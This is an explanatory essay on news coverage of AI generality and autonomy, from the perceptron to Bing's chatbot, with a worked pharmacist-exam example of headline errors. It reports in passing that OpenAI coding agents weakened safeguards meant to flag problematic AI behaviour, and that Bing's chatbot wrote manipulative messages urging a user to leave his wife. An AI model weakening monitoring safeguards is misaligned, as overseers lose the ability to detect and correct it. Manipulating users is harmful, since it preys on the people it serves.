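# How news media portray the generality of AI systems, and what follows for policy

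## What do generality and autonomy mean, and how can a news story get them wrong?

Most people, and many legislators, learn what artificial intelligence (AI) can do from the news. Journalists have written about AI systems since the late 1950s, starting with the perceptron, an early learning machine. They later covered chess programs and, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots and then agents, which carry out a job over many steps. Reporters have to convey a system's generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do well, and its autonomy, meaning how far it works without a person steering it. A reporter can make an overclaim, crediting a system with more of either than the evidence supports, or a dismissal, crediting it with less or writing off its prospects too early.

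In journalism research, a frame is the angle a reporter gives a story by selecting some aspects of an issue and leaving out others. The same test result can be framed as a story about progress or as one about jobs. Content analysis means coding a defined sample of texts by fixed rules to count how often a frame or claim appears. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues the public or politicians consider important, as distinct from what they come to believe about those issues.

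### One task or many, with or without a person

A single-task system, which many writers call narrow AI, is a program built or trained for one job, such as playing chess. A language model is a system trained to predict text, and people can use it for many tasks nobody separately built it for, such as translating a letter or fixing a spreadsheet formula. ChatGPT is a chatbot that uses a language model. The EU's AI Act has its own legal term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

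Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person directing each step. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A chess engine chooses every move of a game without help but can do nothing else, while a chatbot will attempt almost any written task but does nothing until someone types.

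In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded four systems for generality and autonomy on scales from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot without extra tools | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 |
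| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

A generality of 1 means that a system has mastered one task but can't transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. A 3 means that it works across different domains, such as language and logic. The self-driving car is a clearer example of high autonomy without generality than AlphaGo, which is only one step above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy, on grades that reflect the two researchers' own judgement. The car has the highest autonomy of the four systems but is useful only for driving.

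Autonomy also depends on choices that have little to do with a model's ability. The framework in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) keeps an agent's model, tools and environment fixed and varies only how much the user has to take part. A developer can make the same agent ask permission at every step or let it run to the end. A reporter who knows which model a company used therefore knows little about how independently the product acts.

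Generality is easy to confuse with skill. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two by defining performance as depth, meaning how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality as breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. The paper's September 2023 ratings put the writing checker Grammarly at "expert" but narrow, at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and ChatGPT at general but only "emerging", about level with an unskilled person on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a split between narrow and general is too coarse because generality comes in degrees. This matters for news coverage because a system can become much more general without becoming able to do everything.

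### Why nobody can check a headline about "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most or all cognitive tasks as well as people. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The term has since become shorthand for all sorts of highly capable systems.

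The best-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, deliberately leave out economic value and instead ask whether a system can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt the tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. François Chollet's definition, as Aguilera Briones (2026) summarises it in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at novel tasks, rather than its output or exam-style performance.

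A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. An assistant that matched a well-educated adult at all ten abilities but acted only when asked would score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because their list doesn't include working unsupervised. It would fail OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous". Machines that did most paid work by following routines their makers had trained into them could meet OpenAI's definition but fail Chollet's.

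In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of models at the lowest level of AGI on their scale, "Emerging AGI", and wrote that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people have meant by the term. The two groups disagreed about whether breadth is enough when the answers are unreliable, but barely about what the models could do.

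Aguilera Briones did this more formally, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the six positions on AGI considered, only a performance-based definition supported the claim. It failed under three other types of definition, and it could not be judged under the economic type for lack of data on whether AI was replacing labour. The sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question. One person chose and scored the definitions, so another scorer might change one or two results, but it is hard to see how all six could agree.

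A headline such as "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false until the writer names the test for AGI they have in mind. Without that, even a reader who knew every fact about the system could not check the claim.

The choice of test for AGI can also have financial consequences. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender, two critics of the AI industry, point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. The technology critic Max Read added in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) that the deal allowed OpenAI to end the relationship once its board declared AGI achieved. He wants journalists to drop the term, and says they can do so without denying that AI is powerful. Burnell and colleagues would rather keep the term and measure AGI properly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*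 (2026) argues, more radically, that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so makes a poor yardstick. A news desk can name the definition it is using without settling these disputes, or it can report which tasks the system did, which is usually easier.

### Four errors and one exam

In a made-up case, a university team gives a language model the written licensing exam for pharmacists. The researchers paste in 180 multiple-choice questions, one at a time. The model gets 150 right, and the pass mark is 126. It gets 12 of the 20 dosage calculations wrong. In the press release, a member of the team predicts that such models will check most prescriptions within five years.

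| What the headline does | Headline |
| --- | --- |
| Reports the result accurately | Language model passes pharmacists' written exam but gets most dosage sums wrong |
| Treats success at one task as general ability | AI is now as good as your pharmacist |
| Presents a tool as an independent agent | AI takes on pharmacy exam all by itself, and passes |
| Presents a forecast as a present fact | AI takes over prescription checks |
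| Treats one failure as proof of general incapacity | Dosage blunders show AI is useless in pharmacy |

When a language model passes a licensing exam, the result shows only that it can pass the exam, and the team in the example tested nothing else. The "as good as your pharmacist" version relies on an inference that works for people, because someone who passes has normally also trained at a counter and can talk to a worried customer. Hanna and Bender describe the same mistake on a larger scale: people see a program that is proficient at predicting words and conclude that it can fix social services or climate change. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, found that British news outlets build a similar expectation, which the paper calls pseudo-artificial general intelligence, out of many separate tools.

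Hanna and Bender's own description needs some care, though. A chatbot's makers trained it to predict words, but its generality depends on what people can then do with it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave even ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 out of 5 for generality. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" has described how it works but has not told readers how many things it can do.

The "all by itself" headline misleads by leaving out the people who chose the exam, pasted in the questions and marked the answers. Kaiser, in *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, an essay based on coverage up to November 2023, complains of articles that "give agency to 'AI' where there is none". He blames the bare word "AI", which American journalists use by default and which evokes decades of film robots, and he recommends saying "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence", whichever the writer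 means. That would help with the exam story, but it is less of a safeguard now that some systems do act on their own for long stretches. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A reporter who called those agents "a tool" would have understated their autonomy. Reporters have to find out who did what in each case and choose their wording accordingly.

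The "takes over" headline gets the tense wrong. It presents a forecast as a current event and omits who made the forecast and what date they gave. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein reported that people in AI laboratories and government kept telling him they expected AGI within two or three years. With the sources attached, that is an accurate report of what some people expected. Shortened to "AGI is coming", a phrase Read advises journalists never to use, it sounds settled. The period Klein reported runs into early 2028 and has not ended. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median forecast of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers. Either forecast may prove right, but a headline in the present tense would still be wrong on the day it ran.

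The "useless in pharmacy" headline makes the opposite mistake from the first, generalising just as freely from a failure. Language models have very uneven abilities, which researchers often call jagged. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it earned full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A tester who tried only one of those abilities would have badly misjudged the other. Nobody should let the model in the example work out doses, but its failure at that task is weak evidence of whether it can spot a dangerous combination of drugs, and the next version may not fail in the same way. Burnell and colleagues think people often underestimate or overhype AI tools because there is no clear measure of general intelligence.

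### A yardstick for December 2026

The leading AI systems have broad but uneven abilities, and agents now finish some jobs that would take a person most of a working day. A good recent measure is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers and the coding agents they hand work to. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without human intervention at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, and 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

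In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

The coverage shows that even a careful story can mislead. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar article, ended its headline with "but stumble on core software engineering", so every reader would see that the agents' abilities were uneven. But "core software engineering" is much broader than code for running and serving models. According to the article's summary line, agents failed 75% of such tasks. OpenAI, however, counted the tasks that agents completed without help, so the other 75% may include work that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

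These figures will become outdated, as the 2023 ratings of ChatGPT already have. A fair reader judges a story from 1958 or 2019 by the evidence available at the time, and uses the December 2026 figures only for stories about the systems of that month.

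## How did the press describe programs that could do one thing?

The systems that made AI headlines between 1958 and 2016 each had one skill. The perceptron sorted simple images, Deep Blue played chess, Watson answered quiz clues and AlphaGo played Go. None could apply its skill to a different task, yet some reporters and columnists described each as the start of a thinking machine. Such claims usually came from a sponsor, a company or an inventor, and writers then toned them down or exaggerated them.

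### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced that it was funding a project by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. His perceptron was a design for a machine that would learn to sort images. Rosenblatt (1958) explained in the laboratory's magazine that light sensors passed signals through largely random wiring to a layer of "association units", which together pushed an output towards one of two answers. Units that were active when the machine gave an answer grew stronger, so if an experimenter forced the right answer often enough, similar images later tended to produce it without help.

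Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on a Weather Bureau computer. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, retells the demonstration from press reports. The computer received 100 squares, each on the left or the right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. It did not recognise the figures as squares, and Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random on either side. A perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, whatever their shape. Rosenblatt expected long training to overcome some of this limitation. He calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would correctly identify about 85% of new ones.

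The New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer" and expected it to walk, talk, see and write, and even to "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the report, later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. A second Times report followed on July 13 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* quotes. The headline was just as bold, but the text gave the result of the test with the squares and Rosenblatt's warning that translating speech would take a further, difficult step, so readers could work out how far the machine was from the forecast.

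Other publications made stronger claims. The New Yorker called the unbuilt machine "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised". A Tulsa newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and blamed its handling of the announcement for some of the hostility he met from other scientists.

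He had supplied much of the material himself. In his magazine article that summer, he promised a machine capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". He conceded later in the article that the kind of perceptron he had simulated could not do this. If the experimenter stopped intervening, it gradually came to give the same answer to every input. The promise rested on a theorem about a modified version, in which the units' strength faded over time, and his team was still testing that version. He also looked ahead to perceptrons that would read handwriting, write abstracts for libraries and ride in spacecraft as robot passengers. At the end, he cautioned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical applications were not close.

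That article does not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness. The Times attributed those claims to the Navy, at an event where Rosenblatt gave the demonstration. The Navy had its own reason to want coverage. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the perceptron's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a government body needs press releases to keep public support, and that his office had welcomed the publicity.

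Olazaran rejects the neat story, found in many short histories of AI, that Rosenblatt oversold his machine, other researchers justifiably turned on him, and the money went elsewhere. Rosenblatt admitted the overlap problem in his technical papers from 1958 onwards, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems. His leading critic, Marvin Minsky, belonged to a rival camp that wanted to build intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols, and the two camps competed for the same research funds. According to Olazaran, Minsky's camp used the story of the exaggerated claims to compete for those funds, and it became the official history after they won.

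Olazaran is persuasive about how Rosenblatt dealt with colleagues. But newspaper readers did not see the technical papers, and in 1959 Rosenblatt was still writing that his was the first machine "capable of having original ideas", which is close to what The New Yorker had printed. The largest claims about ability appear to have come from the sponsor and the inventor. Apart from a Tulsa paper's mention of a monster, the press mostly contributed by leaving out the qualifications.

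The rival camp later had the same trouble with reporters. In 1970 a Life magazine article on Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied the quotations. Charles Rosen, one of the robot's developers, told Olazaran that the article contained "a lot of rubbish" but had brought the group a lot of notoriety, and Olazaran thinks it helped them win funding. With a disputed quotation like this, it is no longer possible to be certain whether the scientist or the reporter overclaimed.

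### Deep Blue, 1997

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in New York. It examined about 200 million positions a second, looked many moves ahead, and scored the positions it reached using criteria that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. It could not play any other game, and it did not learn from the match, though IBM's engineers adjusted it between games.

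The strongest praise was for the second game. The blog post *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) reprints the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that "the machine played like a human", with "nuance and subtlety". This was a fair description of the moves, since grandmasters who watched had said they would have taken the computer for one of the great human players. But the computer found those moves through a search that no person could carry out, so their resemblance to human play was little evidence of how it chose them and no evidence of what else it could do.

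Kasparov encouraged this way of talking. He resigned the last game within an hour, and later said that at its finest moment the machine "played like a god", according to an account on the history website Bunk. Journalists naturally quote a defeated champion, who has good reason to describe his opponent as formidable.

IBM staged the match and stood to gain from it, but it claimed less about Deep Blue's intelligence than the columnists did. On its question-and-answer page for the match, the company denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence at all. IBM wanted to demonstrate powerful computers, and a frightening opponent was useful for that whether or not anyone called it intelligent. The New York Times also kept some distance, by making clear that the larger claims were other people's opinions. The day after one of the games, it reported that "pundits" had been calling the rematch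 a milestone in "the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence" even before Kasparov sat down to play.

### Watson, 2011

Jeopardy! is an American quiz show in which contestants race to respond to clues that often depend on puns and indirect hints. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the show's two most successful contestants, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson had no internet connection. It broke each clue into parts, searched a large store of text for hundreds of possible answers, scored each answer against many kinds of evidence, and buzzed in only when its estimated chance of being right was high enough.

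Playing Jeopardy! was a broader skill than playing chess, because clues came in ordinary English and could concern almost any subject, but it was still one job. Watson received the clues as text and could not hear the other players, so it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. In the final round of the first game, under the category "U.S. Cities", it answered Toronto. Its confidence in that answer was low and it sensibly bet little money, but no human contestant would have made the mistake.

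The claims about what Watson would become came mainly from IBM. In the New York Times, John Markoff reported that the company regarded the win as proof of a big step towards machines that understand people and may replace some of them. IBM said almost at once that it would apply the technology to medicine, a plan that later failed. Moving from quizzes to medicine seemed more plausible than moving from chess to medicine would have, since doctors also answer questions from a large body of text. But a quiz clue contains everything a player needs to reach one agreed answer, while a patient's record often lacks the decisive fact, and the doctor has to notice that and find it.

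Reporters could mention IBM's medical plans without endorsing them. In 2013 the Times wrote that IBM's technology "was directed toward new challenges", such as helping doctors with diagnoses in "a research project at the Cleveland Clinic". A careful reader would have understood that nobody had shown it could help with diagnoses.

### AlphaGo, 2016

The board game Go has far more possible positions than chess, too many for a search like Deep Blue's. AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, narrowed the search with neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units and descended from the perceptron. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one,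 about a decade earlier than experts had expected.

Carchidi (2024) writes in *Do submarines swim?* that AlphaGo's victory over Lee shocked observers and profoundly affected how the public and academics saw AI. Much of the excitement concerned a move in the second game that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. The Washington Post ran a piece headlined "What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity". In Wired, Cade Metz wrote that the technology "can teach us about being human". AlphaGo lost only the fourth game, after responding badly to an unexpected move by Lee.

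AlphaGo could only play Go, and DeepMind did not claim otherwise. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis said that the methods were general-purpose and that he hoped to extend them one day to problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of disease. His claim about the methods was partly borne out in 2017, when DeepMind used one learning procedure to produce strong players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, training separate networks for each. A story that says "general-purpose AI wins at Go" describes the program as general when only the method is, so readers would expect AlphaGo itself to be able to play chess.

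Reporters relied heavily on DeepMind's own publications to understand AlphaGo, and the dominant story was its superhuman capacity. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compares AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol with Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. Bory concludes that DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent and un-humanlike system with which people could cooperate fruitfully. In this telling, AlphaGo was a source of beautiful moves, whereas Deep Blue had been a dark presence. Bory argues that AI companies combine storytelling, games and spectacle to advertise what is new in their products, and that stories about beauty and trust make such systems easier to accept.

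Coverage also differed by country. The match made the front page of the New York Times, and the Chinese press followed it intensely. Chinese coverage was more likely than American coverage to frame AlphaGo as non-threatening, probably because of cultural differences and because people in the two countries understand Go differently. The program and the scores were the same in both places, so AlphaGo's abilities cannot explain the difference. A threatening tone is also separate from a claim of generality, since a newspaper can exaggerate what a Go program can do while calling it harmless, or describe it correctly while presenting it as alarming.

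### Why a win at a game looks like general intelligence

A win over a human champion is simple to report because readers can judge a machine's skill more easily from "beat the world champion" than from "97 of 100 squares." A match also produces a clear winner on a known date, in front of cameras, which research seldom does. Chess and Go have long been seen as tests of intellect, so a champion's loss to a machine looks like a defeat of human thought.

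That reputation comes from what the game shows about people. A human champion has had to plan years of training and can also cook dinner, but, as with the pharmacists' exam, a program that has one skill does not necessarily have the others. Deep Blue did not even move its own pieces; an IBM engineer, Joseph Hoane, moved them.

The features that made these games attractive to engineers also limit what people can conclude from a win. The rules of chess and Go never change, both players see the whole board, and a program needs only computing time to play millions of practice games. Hardly any paid work has these features, so a win over a champion is strong evidence of skill at the game but weak evidence of skill at anything else. Companies also choose which contests to enter, and a sensible company enters one it thinks its machine can win.

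### When chess stopped counting

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the same victories, that any task a machine could do had never needed intelligence. In February 1996, after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue but lost one game, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the New York Times that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised it did not. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a computer could play chess without thinking deeply. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* similarly argues that Deep Blue's brute-force search showed how little intelligence grandmaster chess requires. The article's discussion of Go raises the question of what is left for humanity if AI can beat the best players.

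Researchers call this habit of redefining intelligence after each success the AI effect. Primož Krašovec, a critic of the habit, finds it among scholars as well as in popular writing. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) describes a consensus in critical writing about AI that the newer systems based on neural networks are not intelligent at all, and uses AlphaGo as one of its main examples.

Part of Hofstadter's change of view was reasonable. Before Deep Blue, many people believed that only something like human thought could produce championship chess, and the match showed that they were wrong about chess. The mistake is to then treat the next machine as more of the same. The full title of *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* attributes both systems to "brute force", but that description fits AlphaGo much less well. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in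 its first match against a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it had learned which ones were worth examining. A reader who thought of AlphaGo as brute force would have missed the most important change in method, from hand-written criteria to learned ones.

A reporter can avoid both errors by describing the task and the method without judging whether the program is intelligent. For example, "A program that searches 200 million positions a second beat the world champion" conveys the achievement without exaggerating it, and will still be accurate after newer programs appear.

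### Thirty years of the New York Times

Four famous episodes cannot show what ordinary coverage was like. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers per paragraph to judge whether it was about AI, how optimistic it was on a five-point scale, and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and concerns.

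Articles that mentioned AI fell to their lowest share of the Times in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Chess became one of the topics most closely tied to AI in the late 1990s, after Deep Blue's match. But the steep rise began more than a decade after that match and more than a year before Watson's, so the contests gave the Times memorable stories but do not explain why coverage of AI grew. Fast and Horvitz do not know what caused the rise, but they note that it came after neural networks had revived and after a front-page story on a meeting where computer scientists debated AI's risks.

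Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s, but that trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. The researchers also counted a concern as present if just one of three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one in five marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed those errors but missed 41% of the paragraphs that did express it. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, compared with 97% on whether it concerned AI.

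The researchers treat the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, which is a large assumption. As a partial check, they trained a program to detect fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where the fear also rose. Reddit's users don't represent the general public either, but the result makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newsroom.

The study offers little on the perceptron. Fast and Horvitz also collected the Times's article summaries from 1956 to 1986, and only 40 of them mentioned AI, the first in 1977. When the paper wrote about robots in the 1950s, it mostly meant missiles, one of which it called "the almost human robot of the skies". The reports of July 1958 used other words for the perceptron, so a search for "artificial intelligence" misses the most extravagant forecast of the period.

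The study also did not assess whether articles were accurate. A report that Watson would soon be diagnosing patients and one that it had won a quiz fairly could both count as optimistic.

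## How did the press describe language models that could do many things?

Reporters could describe Deep Blue or AlphaGo accurately by naming the one thing it did. From 2019 that no longer worked, because companies had begun to build language models that could each translate, summarise, answer questions and, before long, write code. Hardly anyone outside DeepMind ever played AlphaGo, but from late 2022 any journalist could test ChatGPT by typing in a question, then print the reply. The first big scare about chatbots came earlier, though, and concerned bots with a single skill.

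### Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech described chatbots they had trained to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots learned by trial and error, and in some experiments the researchers rewarded them only for getting a good deal, not for writing proper English. After thousands of conversations the bots produced lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", which Fortune's AI editor translates as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the rewards to favour normal English and carried on.

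Fast Co. Design reported this calmly in mid-July. Two weeks later, other outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), most Indian news sites took the story from a wire agency, which cited a Tech Times report, which linked to a story published a day earlier on a site called Inquisitr. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and no shutdown. He said that by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down an AI whenever they stop a job on a computer.

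Reporters overstated the bots' autonomy by describing a routine change by engineers as an emergency response to something the bots had decided to do. The bots could only trade imaginary hats. The Register's correction went slightly too far the other way in saying that the bots were "hardly speaking in a language". Lewis acknowledged that in some sense they had a simple language, and other laboratories had seen the same effect. Almost nobody reported the useful result, a technique that let a bot simulate how a conversation might go before choosing what to say.

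### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model on eight million web pages only to predict the next word of a text. But web pages include translations, questions with answers, and articles with summaries, so a model that learns to predict the next word well also learns something about translating, answering questions, and summarizing. Users could choose a task by how they began the text. For example, GPT-2 would attempt a summary if a user added "TL;DR", which internet users put before a summary, to the end of an article.

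According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could do rudimentary translation, summarising, reading comprehension and question answering "without task-specific training", though OpenAI called its scores on these tasks "far from state-of-the-art". GPT-2 set a record of 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. People score above 92%. OpenAI expected the results to improve with more text and more computing power.

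Most of the attention went to OpenAI's decision, in the same announcement, to withhold the full model because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. The version it published was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was right. However, the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

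Cockburn's (2019) article in the Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, was more careful than its headline. It quoted OpenAI's reasons for limiting the release at length and mentioned that the company's showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, had taken ten attempts. But it described GPT-2 only as a text generator, without mentioning that it could also translate and answer questions. Readers got an exaggerated account of the danger and did not learn how general the system was. At least one report, in TechRadar, did better by noting that GPT-2 was more general-purpose than other systems.

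The Next Web reported that OpenAI's representatives later said they had been worried about text generators in general and did not know this one to be dangerous. It blamed both the company, for putting a new model and a debate about publishing into the same email, and the reporters who went along with it. It called GPT-2 "old hat" and suggested the headline "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a similar view among academic language researchers, many of whom thought the media shouldn't cover the model because it was nothing special.

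These descriptions were too dismissive even given the evidence available that week, because OpenAI's announcement listed several tasks that one model could do without being trained for any of them. The sceptics had a better case about danger. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although outside researchers working with the company had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

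### The Guardian's robot essay, 2020

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and much more fluent. On 8 September that year, the Guardian printed an opinion piece by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The piece is in the first person, and an explainer from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes its line "My brain is boiling with ideas!"

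An editor's note under The Guardian's article explained how the newspaper had made it. According to The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), the editors asked GPT-3 for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI and supplied the opening, including the sentences "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence." GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors joined the best parts of each. They did not publish the originals, which Daniel Leufer, then a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said would have been interesting to see.

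The word "entire" in the Guardian's headline overstated GPT-3's autonomy, since people chose the subject, the argument and the first-person voice, and made the final selection. The headline also missed the news that GPT-3 could write a passable column although nobody had built it to write columns. The Next Web suspected that the editors had thrown away a lot of gibberish, while the Guardian said it could have run any one of the essays whole. Either may be right, but readers could not check because the newspaper did not publish the originals.

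### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine, 2022

LaMDA was a Google language model for conversation. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was assigned to check it for prejudiced or hateful answers. After many chats he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences, and the Washington Post reported his claim in June 2022. Google put him on paid leave and fired him in July for breaching its confidentiality agreement. The company said it had reviewed LaMDA eleven times and that his claims were unfounded, according to The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?* (2022).

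Most outlets were careful to present Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot was sentient as one man's belief. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) put the attribution in the headline and Google's denial in the first sentence. But some reporters made the field sound divided when nearly everyone else in it disagreed with Lemoine. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) asked whether AI can "come alive" and referred to a debate "raging in Silicon Valley". By contrast, Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

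Lemoine's evidence was a set of transcripts, which could not show whether LaMDA was sentient, because a model that has learned from human writing will usually answer questions about its feelings as people do. Hardly any reporters could try LaMDA themselves, so they had to choose between Lemoine's account and Google's. Sentience is also a separate question from generality and autonomy. Whether or not LaMDA had feelings, it replied only when someone typed to it, and a reader could follow the whole affair without learning what else such a model could be used for.

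### ChatGPT and "Sydney", 2022–2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT online, free and in a simple chat window. The underlying model was a refinement of GPT-3, so access had improved more than ability. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. Many journalists opened their stories with a paragraph written by ChatGPT and revealed this a few lines later.

Trying the system was better than relying on a press release, because reporters could see both its range and its mistakes. But a dozen questions cover only a dozen tasks. Direct access also made it easier for reporters to exaggerate or dismiss the system's abilities, since anyone could now produce a striking success or failure.

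In the best-known test, in February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked for about two hours with the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney (Microsoft's internal code name for it), declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The front-page headline was "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out". Microsoft's chief technology officer later called the article one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece by a critic of alarming AI coverage.

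Unlike the Guardian's editors, the Times published the full transcript, and Roose told readers that he had pushed the chatbot beyond its normal uses, for instance by asking about its "shadow self", a term from the psychologist Carl Jung. Readers could check how far his questions had led it. He had also found a real fault. Microsoft had released a product that wrote manipulative messages over a long conversation, and within days the company limited how long conversations could run.

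Retellings of Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot were more misleading than the first reports. According to Freethink, people now know the episode as the "Sydney tried to break up my marriage" story, which makes a series of strange sentences sound like a plan. The chatbot could search the web and write text, but it could not call Roose's wife.

### A year of coverage, counted

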